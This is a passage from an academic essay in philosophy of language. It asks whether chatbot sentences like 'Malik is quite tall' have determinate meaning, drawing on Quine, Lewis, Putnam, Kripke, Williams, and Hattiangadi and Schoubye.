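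In the kind of world where only Malik is tall, "Malik is tall" is true on all six interpretations, because "is tall" always applies to whichever boy "Malik" refers to. Where only Tom and Omar are tall, it is false on all six. To see that this holds generally, write p(x) for the proxy of x:

> "Malik is tall" is true in world w
> if and only if p(Malik) is the proxy of some boy who is tall in w
> if and only if Malik is tall in w

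The last step depends on the rule that no two boys share a proxy. More complicated sentences keep their truth conditions too. "Someone is tall" is true when at least one boy is tall, and replacing each tall boy with his proxy doesn't change how many there are. For "is taller than", one replaces both the taller boy and the shorter one with their proxies.

So "Malik is tall" is true in the same four of the eight kinds of world on every interpretation. The six interpretations give it one proposition if propositions are sets of worlds, but six if propositions consist of objects and properties. Even the first two rows then give different propositions, although "Malik" refers to Malik in both, because "is tall" expresses a different property in each. If only Tom were tall, "is tall" would apply to Tom on the first interpretation and to Omar on the second. Bostrom (1995) likewise notes in *Understanding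 Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* that meaning could be indeterminate on one of these models and determinate on the other.

Inscrutable reference therefore undermines the claim that a statement has a single content only if propositions have structure. It also can't explain what was troubling about the chatbot's remark. No permutation turns "tall for a boy of five" into "tall for a human being", because permutations preserve truth conditions and the two phrases differ in theirs.

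Hilary Putnam used the same construction in his model-theoretic argument, to which Lewis's idea of naturalness is partly a reply. Nimtz replies instead that using a language involves more than truth conditions. When Sita looks at Malik and calls him tall, she is responding to what she sees. An interpretation on which she is talking about Tom, who is at home, gets her truth conditions right, but Tom isn't where she is looking. Nimtz argues that a proxy must always be where the original is, that it must be able to cause things if the original can, and that the proxies for the things a word applies to must all be of one kind. These conditions exclude most of Quine's examples, such as replacing each object with the rest of the physical universe. A few odd interpretations survive, such as one on which "tiger" applies to the surfaces of tigers, so reference is at worst slightly indeterminate. I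 find this convincing for things that speakers can see, but it helps less with numbers, which have no location.

### What a whole sentence means

Quine's other conclusion is more radical. He held that two manuals can disagree about whole sentences, so that one translates a sentence as something true and the other translates it as something false. If he is right, a sentence can lack a single content on both models of propositions. He gave his main argument in a 1970 paper on the reasons for indeterminacy:

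1. Different physical theories can fit all possible observations equally well.
2. A translator can connect a foreigner's theory with her own only by matching observation sentences, which are sentences like "Rabbit" that nearly everyone in a community assents to in the same circumstances.
3. So she can attribute either of two such theories to the foreigner, even when she has translated all his observation sentences.
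4. If all the physical facts leave a question about translation open, it has no answer.

Bostrom discusses Henri Poincaré's example of two theories that no measurement could tell apart. On one, space is infinite, and on the other, it is finite but everything, including rulers, shrinks on its way to the edge. Translators using one manual might attribute the first theory to a foreign physicist, while translators using a rival manual might attribute the second. Bostrom objects that the physicist's words for size and distance also occur in ordinary conversation, and it isn't obvious that the rival manual could translate them there.

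Noam Chomsky objected that every science goes beyond its data. Physicists don't conclude that there is no fact about the shape of space just because two theories fit their observations, so he saw no reason for linguists to conclude that there is no fact about meaning. In effect, Chomsky accused Quine of mistaking underdetermination for indeterminacy. Quine (1968), in his *Replies*, agreed that the two sciences are alike up to a point. But he argued that we have nothing beyond our best physics to appeal to, so we adopt one physical theory and treat it as fact. He thought both manuals would still fit after we had done so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his claim that the indeterminacy of translation "withstands even … the whole truth about nature".

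Quine therefore did see the difference between underdetermination and indeterminacy, but he needed to show that both manuals would fit all the facts. Robert Kirk pressed this point with a dilemma. If correct translation requires only matching observation sentences, indeterminacy follows immediately and the argument about physics is unnecessary. If it requires more, the argument about physics doesn't show that the other requirements leave anything open. Bostrom suggests two kinds of further facts that might matter to correct translation. Two theories with the same observable consequences may differ in structure, and this may show in how people state them. Facts about a speaker's psychology may also make it more likely that he believes one of them.

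The thesis about whole sentences is therefore unproven. It is also least plausible for the simplest sentences, since Quine held that the more directly a sentence depends on what people perceive, the less its translations can diverge. For example, "The scarf is blue", said by someone looking at the scarf, is one of the safest sentences to translate.

If the thesis is nonetheless true, it applies to all speakers, and Sita's remark doesn't express a determinate proposition any more than a chatbot's does. Quine endorsed Gilbert Harman's view that the thesis amounts to denying that there are propositions independent of any particular language. If there were such propositions, a correct translation would be one that expressed the same proposition as the original.

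### Stimulus and assent in a chatbot

The linguist could study a chatbot instead of a man. If the chatbot takes only text, its only stimulations are strings of tokens. We can count it as assenting to a sentence if, when asked whether the sentence is true, it gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". The stimulus meaning of "The scarf is blue" is then the class of texts that would prompt a yes, together with the class that would prompt a no. This is easier to test than a person's stimulus meaning, because a researcher can restart the model and ask again under identical conditions, whereas a person remembers the last question.

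All this stimulation is verbal, however. A text-only chatbot may assent to "The scarf is blue" after reading that the scarf is the colour of a clear sky, but this helps the linguist only if she has already translated "sky". The chatbot has no observation sentences in Quine's sense, so nothing it says gives her a starting point outside language. It also doesn't see Malik when it writes about him, so Nimtz's restrictions don't exclude any of the six interpretations. Someone could even swap "blue" with "green" and "sky" with "grass", and adjust other words to match, unless the structure of colour space prevents it. The chatbot differs from Sita in this way, at least if we leave aside the people who wrote its training text.

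What counts as assent is also less clear. The philosopher Gerald Massey devised a manual that treats every assertion as a denial of the opposite, so that someone who seems to assert that the scarf is blue is really denying that it isn't. Bostrom compares this to a theory on which objects fall upwards, but "upwards" means downwards. He replies that physical facts about people give assent and dissent a reasonably clear meaning. A chatbot that only answers questions provides fewer such facts than a person does. One that can also shop online provides more, because its user can tell it to buy the scarf only if it's blue, and we can see whether it does.

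A chatbot that takes images is much more like the man in Quine's story. It receives an image as a grid of numbers that record the colour at each point, much as a person's eye receives light. Researchers can show it thousands of scarves, ask whether each is blue and compare its answers with people's. They can also find which region of the image affects its answer, which gives them something like the connection to a place that Nimtz requires. Images also add a new candidate, since the chatbot's words might apply to pictures of scarves rather than to scarves. And they do little to settle Malik's comparison class, because a photograph of a boy doesn't show whom the chatbot is comparing him with.

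Quine wouldn't have expected a model's weights to settle what its sentences mean, even though researchers who have the weights can inspect them completely, which nobody can do with a brain. In his reply to Harman, he described a disposition as a hypothetical state of an internal mechanism. Researchers can use the weights to calculate how likely the model is to give any reply to any text, but this only reveals its dispositions, and Quine already allowed the linguist to know all of a speaker's dispositions.

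Those who don't share Quine's restriction to behaviour can also use the model's weights as evidence. Two programs can give the same answers by different calculations, and inspecting them would show which calculation each performs. Inspecting the weights might show whether information about five-year-olds helps produce "quite tall". But it couldn't show which of the six interpretations is correct, because the weights are the same under all six. If the model has a vector for "Malik", something outside the model has to make it stand for Malik rather than Tom.

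### How much assertions can reveal

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text could not learn what the text means. One reply is that text contains indirect evidence about meaning. For example, programmers assert that two expressions have the same value, as in "assert x == 3", and people write sentences such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns". In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues investigated mathematically how much a system could learn from such assertions.

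They gave their imaginary system a perfect source of information about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. For each expression, the system may query this source any finite number of times and must then produce a representation of the expression. A second program, which can't query the source, must determine from these representations which expressions have the same value in any given context.

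This is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a condition that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. The system goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value as the expression being represented, and uses that string's position as the representation. "4" and "2 + 2" therefore get the same number.

Merrill and colleagues also proved that the task can be impossible if values vary with context. They constructed a family of languages, each with a secret number M that is either a whole number or infinite. One expression in these languages is true when a number n, given in the context, is less than M. Suppose the system has checked every n up to 1,000 and found the expression true each time. M could still be 1,001 or infinite, and the expression is false in the first case and true in the second when n is 1,001.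 The same problem arises however many values the system checks. If n could never exceed a million, however, the system could determine the expression's value for every n with about 20 checks, by repeatedly halving the range. So the impossibility depends on requiring perfect answers in infinitely many contexts.

A further theorem concerns text by many authors. Suppose the system learns that two sentences match whenever at least one author gives them the same truth-value. Suppose also that there are two authors, who both consider sentence A false. They may both consider sentence B false, or one may consider it true. Either way, at least one author gives A and B the same truth-value, so the system receives the same information and can't tell whether any author considers B true, however many queries it makes.

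These theorems come from a debate about systems that learn only from text, and Merrill and colleagues made no strong claims about natural language. In their model, the value of an expression depends on the surrounding text but not on the state of the world, and a system that makes even rare mistakes counts as a failure. They left a probabilistic version for future work. The assumptions also don't fit chatbots that receive images or see the results of programs they run.

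Even within the model, the theorems don't establish indeterminacy, because M has a definite value in each language. The system can't find that value, but this is underdetermination. The positive theorem doesn't remove the inscrutability of reference either, because a successful system learns which expressions share a value, but not what the value is. If we exchanged Malik and Tom throughout, the system would receive the same answers.

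### Taking the chatbot's English at face value

Quine accepted that his argument applies to our own language too, so nothing settles whether an English speaker's "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to something else. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock have objected that people surely know what they mean by their own words. Quine answered that we take our home language at face value. In English, "rabbit" trivially refers to rabbits, and we need a translation manual only to relate our words to someone else's. Nimtz complains that this avoids the problem instead of solving it.

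An English reader of a chatbot's English is strictly translating, because the words are not her own, but she can use the simplest translation manual, which translates each word as itself. We already do this with other English speakers because it makes conversation go smoothly, and it works with chatbots too. We would stop if a neighbour kept calling green scarves blue. A text-only chatbot can't look at a scarf and make this mistake, so the reader has fewer chances to discover that the manual is wrong, but this gives her no reason to prefer an odder one.

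Taking the words at face value therefore deals well enough with the problems of rabbit parts and permuted boys. Keefe's defence of reports about Harry's baldness also covers the report that the chatbot called Malik tall, because any permutation that changes what the chatbot's "Malik" refers to also changes what the reader's "Malik" refers to.

Interpreting a sentence by repeating it word for word doesn't work when it contains words whose content depends on the circumstances. If a chatbot writes "I am ready", the reader can't adopt the sentence as her own, or she would conclude that she is ready. "Malik is quite tall" causes the same problem less obviously. The reader can repeat it and preserve its standing meaning, but she still has to supply a comparison class, and readers who supply different ones may disagree about whether the sentence is true.

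## Lewis's theory of interpretation and the ties it leaves

David Lewis thought that much more bears on meaning than a linguist's record of which sentences people assent to. He explained what gives people's words meaning by appealing to what they want, what they expect of one another and how they act on what they hear. One of his two accounts begins with a population that shares a language, and the other begins with a single person about whom we know only the physical facts.

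### Truthfulness and trust

In "Languages and Language" (1975), Lewis defined a language as a function that pairs each sentence with a meaning. A meaning is a set of possible worlds, and for some sentences the set varies with the circumstances. Any such function counts as a language, even one that nobody speaks, such as one that matches English except that "The scarf is blue" means that the scarf is green. Lewis therefore had to explain what makes a population use one language rather than another.

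His answer was that the population has a convention, a regularity that people keep up because others do, although another would have served as well. Driving on the left is an example. *Lewis on languages and language* (2009) quotes his definition of being truthful in a language, which is to try never to utter sentences that are not true in it. Someone who is trusting in the language believes what she hears people say in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives six conditions for truthfulness and trust in a language L to be a convention:

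1. Everyone in the community is truthful and trusting in L.
2. Everyone believes that the others are.
3. This belief gives each of them a reason to be truthful and trusting in L too.
4. They generally prefer everyone to conform rather than almost everyone.
5. L is not the only language that could have met conditions 3 and 4.
6. Everyone knows all this, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

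Suppose Sita tells Malik's mother that it's raining. Sita wants her to take an umbrella if and only if she needs one, so Sita has a reason to say this only when it's true. Malik's mother believes her because she expects Sita to be truthful. Neither would gain by switching on her own to a language in which the same words mean that it's dry.

In his earlier book *Convention* (1969), Lewis required only truthfulness. Schwarz, in *Language Use Without Trust*, wonders whether Lewis had any good reason to add trust. In a later post, *Trust and Dyadic Conventions*, he argues that the addition is mostly redundant, because anyone who takes part in a convention of truthfulness already expects others to speak truly.

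A deeper objection concerns the beliefs in conditions 2 and 6, which Lewis needs to have contents before the speakers' words have meanings. Jackman, in *Convention and Language*, objects that this makes speakers "conceptually autonomous", which conflicts with how we describe people's thoughts when we assume that they share a language. For example, a man may not be sure which shade the word "turquoise" names. If he says that his sister's scarf is turquoise, we still report him as believing that it's turquoise, and we use the word with its shared meaning.

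### A cluster of precise languages

Each of Lewis's languages is a function that assigns every sentence an exact set of possible worlds, so "tall" has a sharp threshold in each of them, though it has none in English. Lewis concluded that a convention confines people to a cluster of very similar languages, never to just one. These languages differ on whether a few sentences are true in some possible worlds, and people may settle those differences however they like.

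If the thresholds for calling a five-year-old boy tall run from 110 to 118 cm, the cluster contains nine languages. When Sita says that Malik, at 130 cm, is tall, she is truthful in all nine. If she says it of a boy who is 117 cm, she is truthful in eight. In a 1979 paper, Lewis added that people treat a sentence as true enough if it is true on a large enough part of the range, and that how much is enough changes during a conversation. So Sita's remark about the second boy would probably count as true enough while she was choosing clothes, but not if someone had just insisted on strict standards.

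On this view, vagueness lies in the relation between people and languages. Each language is precise, but people's conduct does not single out any one of them. The languages in the cluster must be similar, however, and a language in which "tall" always meant "tall for a human being" would be too different to belong. English speakers call some children tall every day, and nearly all of these remarks would be false in that language.

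### Whether a chatbot takes part in the convention

The people whose rankings help to train a chatbot usually rank true answers above false ones, so the trained model tends to write sentences that are true in English. One could call this a trained form of trying to be truthful, but it doesn't meet Lewis's third condition. Sita is truthful partly because she expects others to trust her, whereas a model with the same weights would give the same answers to the same questions even if everyone had stopped trusting chatbots. The training also doesn't select exactly for truth, because raters reward answers that merely convince them.

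A defender of the chatbot could point out that parents train children to speak truly long before the children have any views about what other speakers expect. Children do enter the convention this way, but they later acquire the expectations that Lewis describes. It is an open question whether a chatbot has anything that corresponds to those expectations.

The chatbot's sentences can have meanings even if it doesn't belong to the population. The convention selects a cluster of functions that give every English sentence a meaning, whoever or whatever produces it. A recorded voice at a railway station isn't trying to be truthful, yet passengers learn from it that their train is late. But the station's staff chose that recording for its meaning, whereas nobody chose the chatbot's sentence.

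The users' trust and the model's trained truthfulness may also fit different languages. English allows blue to end anywhere from shade 40 to shade 60 on the paint maker's chart. Suppose a model has learned to call everything up to shade 65 blue. Its statements about colour are most often true in a language just outside the English cluster, but its users trust them as English. Two people in this situation would probably notice and adjust. The model may adjust within a conversation if a user corrects it, but its weights normally stay the same until the developers retrain it.

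Lewis's account favours the users' language, because it is the only one that has a convention. If the model calls a scarf of shade 63 blue, it has written a false English sentence, so a chatbot outside the convention can still make determinate mistakes about colour. But the users' trust can't settle every interpretation, because the convention doesn't supply a comparison class for "Malik is quite tall".

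### From physical facts to beliefs and meanings

Lewis's other account tries to find what a particular person contributes. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what causes what in his body, but nothing about his mind or language. The task is to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, stresses that Lewis is asking how the physical facts make it true that Karl believes one thing rather than another, not how anyone could discover this. The all-knowing interpreter is only a way of dramatizing that question.

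Lewis proposed six constraints on a correct interpretation:

- Charity: Karl believes and wants roughly what we would in his place. If his evidence was misleading, he makes the mistakes that we would have made.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way his body moves.
- Truthfulness: some of his beliefs and desires are his part of a convention of truthfulness in his language.
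- Generativity: a finite and reasonably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- Manifestation: unless he has a reason for deception or secrecy, he is disposed to say what he believes.
- Triangle: he has the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours.

These principles come from what Lewis called our common-sense theory of persons, and he allowed that the list might be incomplete. In his preferred order, an interpreter first uses charity and rationalization to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything he does and all the evidence he has had. She then looks for meanings that make him truthful and that simple rules can generate. She uses the triangle principle to state his beliefs as he would express them himself.

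Before Sita speaks, for example, she puts back a pair of trousers made for five-year-olds and looks for a larger pair. This makes sense if she wants trousers that fit Malik and believes that he is tall for his age. When she then says "Malik is quite tall", the principle of truthfulness connects her sentence with this belief. The belief that he is tall for a human being wouldn't explain what she did, and it would be unreasonable for someone looking at a boy of 130 cm.

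The American philosopher Donald Davidson had given a more austere version of radical interpretation. His interpreter knows which sentences a speaker holds true and in which circumstances, and she works out the speaker's beliefs and meanings together, guided mainly by charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses his example of a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can take "blue" to mean green and credit the speaker with a true belief, or take it to mean blue and credit the speaker with a false one. Davidson thought either would do, provided the interpreter adjusted the rest of her interpretation to fit. He compared this to choosing between Fahrenheit and centigrade, a choice that doesn't make temperature any less real.

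The comparison with temperature scales isn't entirely reassuring, because her sentence is true on one interpretation and false on the other, whereas changing the scale never makes a true report false. Lewis complained that Davidson's method relies too much on language and ignores the role of belief outside language. If the speaker wants a dress to match her emerald ring and buys a green one, she evidently sees that emeralds are green, and her word "blue" means green. Lewis suspected that Davidson's problem might be severely indeterminate by itself, even if the full problem had a fairly determinate solution.

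### Lewis's view of ties

Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. He thought it hopeless to deny that the truth conditions of whole sentences leave open what their parts mean, as in the permuted interpretations of "Malik is tall". He also accepted that an interpreter may have to compromise between the constraints, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief, and that different compromises may be equally good. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about beliefs, desires or truth conditions. He called this his "Credo", and it is a statement of faith more than an argument. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed such a disagreement, he would conclude that a constraint was missing.

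Thresholds for "tall" look like a counterexample to the Credo, because an interpretation that sets the threshold at 114 cm seems to fit Sita's evidence and behaviour exactly as well as one that sets it at 115 cm. Lewis could answer that people's use of "tall" is never quite consistent, so no sharp threshold fits it perfectly and the tied interpretations are only compromises. He could also say that an interpretation should assign Sita the whole cluster of languages. Either answer protects the Credo by accepting that nothing selects one threshold.

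In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis says that if several interpretations are equally good and better than all others, Karl's attitudes and meanings are indeterminate wherever those interpretations conflict. We may still describe him by counting only what the tied interpretations agree on or, more daringly, by giving him everything that any of them assigns. With the nine thresholds, the first option gives the remark about the boy of 113 cm at most what the nine contents have in common, and the second gives it all nine.

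### Putnam's argument and natural properties

In the late 1970s Hilary Putnam argued that constraints such as Lewis's leave what words refer to almost entirely open. His model-theoretic argument starts from an ideal theory of the world, one that is consistent and agrees with every observation. Because the theory is consistent, it has a model, which is a collection of objects (perhaps only numbers) with an interpretation of the theory's words that makes all its sentences true. If the model has as many objects as the world, we can pair each object in the model with one in the world, and the theory will be true of the real world if we interpret each word as applying to the partners of the things it applied to in the model.

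The permutation of Malik, Tom and Omar began with a correct interpretation and preserved its truth conditions. Putnam's construction need not begin with a correct interpretation, and although it makes the ideal theory true in the actual world, it may change whether the theory's sentences are true in other possible worlds. A realist who believes that even an ideal theory could be false has to explain why this easily constructed interpretation is wrong.

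Putnam rejected the reply that "scarf" refers to scarves because scarves cause people to use the word. He argued that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and that a new interpretation of "cause" will make that sentence true as well. He concluded, "We interpret our languages, or nothing does", as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Lewis thought that this mistakes what a constraint is. If reference depends on causes, a correct interpretation must connect words with their actual causes, not just make the sentence "Reference depends on causes" true. But he agreed that making our theories true can't fix reference by itself, and in papers of 1983 and 1984 he added a constraint that doesn't depend on us. Some properties, which Lewis called natural, mark real similarities among things. The constraint is that, other things being equal, a word refers to the more natural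 of two candidates.

He illustrated this with "grue", a word Nelson Goodman invented. In the Encyclopedia's version, "grue" applies to green things up to some future time and to blue things afterwards. Until then, every use of "green" fits both green and grue. But green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't, so "green" means green.

Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis thought physics was discovering the perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge. Any other property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of these. The best interpretation balances naturalness against fit with what people say and do. It may make some ordinary remarks false, but it mustn't make most of them false in order to assign a more natural property.

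### Four interpretations of "blue"

Suppose a chatbot's training text calls 1,000 objects blue, and the writers were mistaken about ten of them. Each pure hue has a wavelength, and blue becomes green at around 495 nanometres (billionths of a metre). For simplicity, suppose also that each object has one pure hue and that no object's hue falls between 495 and 496 nm. The table compares four candidates for what "blue" applies to.

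| "Blue" applies to | Uses it makes correct | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Blue things, with the border at 495 nm | 990 | Short |
| Blue things, with the border at 496 nm | 990 | Equally short |
| Blue things that the training text mentions, and green things that it doesn't | 990 | Longer |
| Blue things, and also the ten objects that the writers got wrong | 1,000 | Much longer |

The last candidate fits the text best, but it implies that nobody who wrote the text ever made a mistake about blue. Naturalness counts heavily against it because its definition needs ten exceptions. The candidate that depends on the training text fits as well as ordinary blue does, but naturalness excludes it too, because it joins two colours using an irrelevant fact about a text. It would also make "The scarf is blue" true of a user's new green scarf.

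Naturalness favors neither 495 nor 496 nm as the border of "blue". The two definitions differ by one numeral, and the things on each side of one border are about as alike as those on each side of the other. More text might describe objects between the two borders, and if its writers called six of ten such objects blue, the border at 496 nm would fit slightly better. But giving more weight to painters, to recent text or to what people would say on reflection could reverse this advantage, and nothing in Lewis's theory selects one measure of fit. The tie therefore remains unless one claims, as an epistemicist could, that a single measure is nonetheless correct.

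The same happens with most degree words. Heights vary continuously, and every threshold for "tall" is as natural as its neighbours. Naturalness helps more with words such as "bent", because having no bend is a special point on the scale. By contrast, a word that roughly fits gold has only one highly natural candidate meaning nearby, because each gold atom has 79 protons and no element has 79 and a half.

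Naturalness may even favour the wrong comparison class. Human beings are a biological species, while five-year-old boys are a group that matters mostly to parents, schools and clothes shops. If only naturalness counted, "Malik is quite tall" would mean, falsely, that he is quite tall for a human being. Sita's evidence and behaviour rule out this reading, so any interpretation of a chatbot needs something that does the same.

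### Plus and quus

A stranger candidate tests whether a speaker's dispositions could do the work without naturalness. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagined a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. He defined a function called quus:

> x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
> x quus y = 5, otherwise

When asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic says she should have answered 5, because she has always meant quus by "plus". Every sum she did before this one fits both addition and quus. If she recalls a rule she learned, such as counting two heaps together, the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way.

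Kripke raised three objections to the obvious answer, which is that she was disposed to say 125 even before anyone asked. First, her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies. Second, she is disposed to make mistakes, and if her dispositions determined which function she meant, those mistaken answers would be correct. Third, what she means by "plus" should determine how she ought to answer, and a disposition concerns only how she would answer.

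The same objections apply to a chatbot, even though researchers can calculate its dispositions. Some numbers are too long for it to process, however good it is at arithmetic. If it draws its tokens at random, its disposition is a set of probabilities for different answers. To get a function from these, one has to pick one answer each time, for example the most probable, and where that answer is wrong the function isn't addition. If these answers define what the chatbot means by "plus", none of them can count as a mistake. A program that calls a calculator has the same problem, because calculators also have limits and faults.

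Lewis answered Kripke that addition is more natural than quus, since it needs no exception at 57, and that someone who means to go on in the same way as before is adding. John Hawthorne raised a similar problem for Lewis's conventions in 1990. Nobody would utter a sentence a million words long, and if someone did, hearers wouldn't trust it, so truthfulness and trust don't give it a meaning. Lewis replied in 1992 that use fixes the meanings of the sentences people actually use, and that the simplest grammar extends these to the rest. He called the alternatives "bent" grammars, because their rules change for sentences nobody uses.

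This answer works only if there is a straight way to continue. Addition involves no arbitrary number like 57, but every precise threshold for "tall" does, and 114 cm is no less arbitrary than 115 cm.

### Doing without naturalness

Many philosophers dislike the idea that the world helps determine what our words mean. Lewis treated it as a primitive fact that certain properties are perfectly natural, and it isn't obvious why such a fact should matter to a speaker who has never heard of it. Colour is a further difficulty, because two scarves that look the same blue may reflect different mixtures of light, so blue is far from simple in physical terms. Lewis can say that use overrules naturalness here, but he didn't say how much weight each should get.

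A preference for natural properties could also mislead us about unfamiliar speakers. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, finds it rather obvious that a language could have simple words for grue-like properties, some so odd that people would have trouble learning them. A model might group things in a way that predicts text well but matches no English word, and it would be a mistake to interpret this grouping as the nearest natural property. Lewis's theory allows for such words if use supports them strongly enough, and people can talk about grue. The risk of misinterpretation is greater when there is little evidence, because naturalness then has more influence.

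Eklund also discusses a principle that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take from Timothy Williamson, according to which the best interpretation maximizes the speaker's knowledge. This excludes the candidate meaning of "blue" that depends on the training text, since under it someone who saw a new blue scarf and called it blue would be wrong. But nobody knows whether a scarf at 495.5 nm is blue, so the principle gives no reason to prefer either of the two borders.

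The most developed alternative comes from the British philosopher J. R. G. Williams, who holds that the correct interpretation is the one that makes a thinker most responsive to reasons. This requires more than consistency, because a consistent person can still believe things on terrible evidence. Williams calls the further requirement substantive rationality. In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) uses it to rule out twisted interpretations, which assign the wrong objects and properties but preserve truth conditions, as the permutation of the three boys did. Thinkers form general beliefs to explain what they observe. The properties in a twisted interpretation are unfit for genuine explanations, so someone who used them would be reasoning badly. On this view, Lewis's preference for green over grue follows from good reasoning.

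Imogen Dickie objected with the example of Sally, who watches red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do. But a demon is hitting them with a tennis racquet on a whim, so redness explains nothing about their flight. Dickie argued that redness then has no advantage over a twisted property, although Sally is plainly thinking about the ball she sees. Williams replies that Sally has reasoned well from misleading data, and that an explanation can be good without being true. To defend this, he has to treat redness as fit for explanation even in a world where it explains nothing. Fitness for explanation then looks much like naturalness under another name. His theory improves on Lewis's by explaining why such a feature matters to what a thinker means, but it still largely relies on that feature.

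Williams's theory also leaves the familiar ties. Sita is equally reasonable whether her "tall" starts at 114 or 115 cm. But she would be less reasonable if she were comparing a boy of 130 cm with adults, so the theory selects a comparison class, at least roughly.

### Interpreting a chatbot by its reasons

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that Malik is five and 130 cm tall and asks what size of trousers to buy. The chatbot replies that Malik is quite tall and recommends a size for eight-year-olds. The remark is true and supports the recommendation if "quite tall" means tall for his age, but it is false and doesn't support the recommendation if it means tall for a human being. Lewis's principle of charity and Williams's appeal to reasons both favour the first interpretation. But they leave a tie between "tall for a five-year-old boy" and "tall for a five-year-old child", as they may for Sita.

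The result is different if a user asks only for a sentence about someone called Malik and the chatbot writes "Malik is quite tall". The chatbot has no evidence about a real boy and no purpose that one comparison class would serve better than another. A novelist who wrote the same sentence would probably have imagined a particular Malik. Unless something in the model has the same role as the novelist's imagined Malik, even classes as different as five-year-old boys and human beings remain tied.

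Both results assume that a chatbot has beliefs for an interpreter to find. Lewis required fairly little for this, since on his view a system of beliefs, desires and meanings is whatever more or less conforms to the constraints. Williams requires more, and says that a creature which produced the right behaviour by consulting a huge table of stored responses would be "as dumb as a toaster", however sensible it seemed. A language model computes its replies instead of looking them up, so this example doesn't rule out that it has beliefs, but it does imply that giving good answers isn't enough to have them.

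Even on Lewis's terms, a chatbot is harder to interpret than Karl. Lewis wanted to work out Karl's beliefs from all his behaviour before assigning meanings to his words. Nearly everything a text-only chatbot does is writing, so its interpreter faces something close to Davidson's problem, which Lewis feared was severely indeterminate. Here too, the interpreter has more evidence if the chatbot can order the trousers itself. David Chalmers has since proposed applying radical interpretation to AI systems.

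By the time he wrote his postscripts, Lewis thought he had been wrong to interpret Karl alone. He compares Karl to a mass-produced pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state means that a particular number is in register 17 because of what that state normally does in calculators of this model. In a defective calculator, the state may do something else, but it still means this. Similarly, Karl has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of his kind assigns to someone in his state, even if another interpretation would fit him better individually.

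It isn't clear what kind a chatbot belongs to. If the kind is all copies of the same model, calling shades up to 65 "blue" is normal for the kind and may well be part of what "blue" means in the chatbot's output. If the kind is everything that produces English, calling those shades "blue" is a defect that all the copies share, and the word means what it means for people. Lewis foresaw this difficulty for Karl. He held that there is further indeterminacy when no fact determines which kind is relevant and the choice affects the interpretation.

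## Whether only a speaker's intentions can select the content

Lewis and Williams let an interpreter draw on everything about a speaker that bears on her words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that her intentions and related attitudes are indispensable, and that without them a sentence has no literal meaning. Their argument has five steps:

1. The same string of words can express different propositions, and nothing in the string itself selects one.
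2. Only the speaker's communicative intentions, together with her beliefs about what the words mean, can select one.
3. If nothing selects a proposition, the string is meaningless.
4. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
5. So what language models write is meaningless.

They defend steps 2 and 4 at length. They say much less about step 3, although the conclusion depends on it.

### Bats, glasses and boots

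In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to mean that kind of bat, and on that interpretation her remark is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention counts for more than her listeners' reasonable interpretation. They add that it would be odd for Sita to say flatly that a bat was stuck there if she couldn't tell which sort it was. If she were only repeating a stranger's words, the stranger's intention would determine what she said, but they think this is rare.

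In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" most naturally refers to Maya. But a reader who knows that Sita needs her red glasses to see distant things may well choose Sita. The glasses could also belong to either woman, which makes four readings. "Malik is quite tall" likewise leaves the comparison class to the speaker. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, so it matters which variety the speaker means to use. But a speaker's intention has limits. In Toronto, Sita can't use the sentence to talk about a car, because she has no reason to expect Canadians to understand her.

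The bat in the window is the best of these cases, because the speaker's intention conflicts with the listeners' evidence and the intention seems to determine the content. Reimer's example of the keys supports the opposite conclusion, since the woman's words are about the keys in her hand, not the ones she has in mind. Every case also has a speaker with intentions, so none can show directly what happens when a sentence has no such speaker.

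### Four readings are not the same as none

Suppose a chatbot writes the two sentences about the glasses and nothing selects a reading. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that it has asserted nothing and that its output is meaningless. But the sentence "Sita saw Maya from a distance" has no pronouns, and all four readings of the other sentence imply that one of the two women was wearing red glasses. If neither was wearing glasses, all four readings are false, and a reader could correct the chatbot without knowing who "she" was.

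The step from "asserted nothing" to "meaningless" is doubtful too. An actor who shouts "The theatre is on fire!" in a play asserts nothing, but his words still mean that the theatre is on fire, which is why they might cause a panic. MacFarlane's example of Bonny and the two banks suggests that a speaker who hasn't chosen between two meanings asserts nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye may therefore be right that the chatbot asserts nothing, but it doesn't follow that its sentence is meaningless.

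Their inference is much stronger if a word's possible meanings are unlimited. If "glasses", "red" and "wearing" could each mean anything, the readings would have nothing in common and a reader would learn nothing from the sentence. So to conclude that the output is meaningless, they must show that every word needs a speaker's intention to fix its meaning, not only words like "bat" and "she".

### From "boot" to every word

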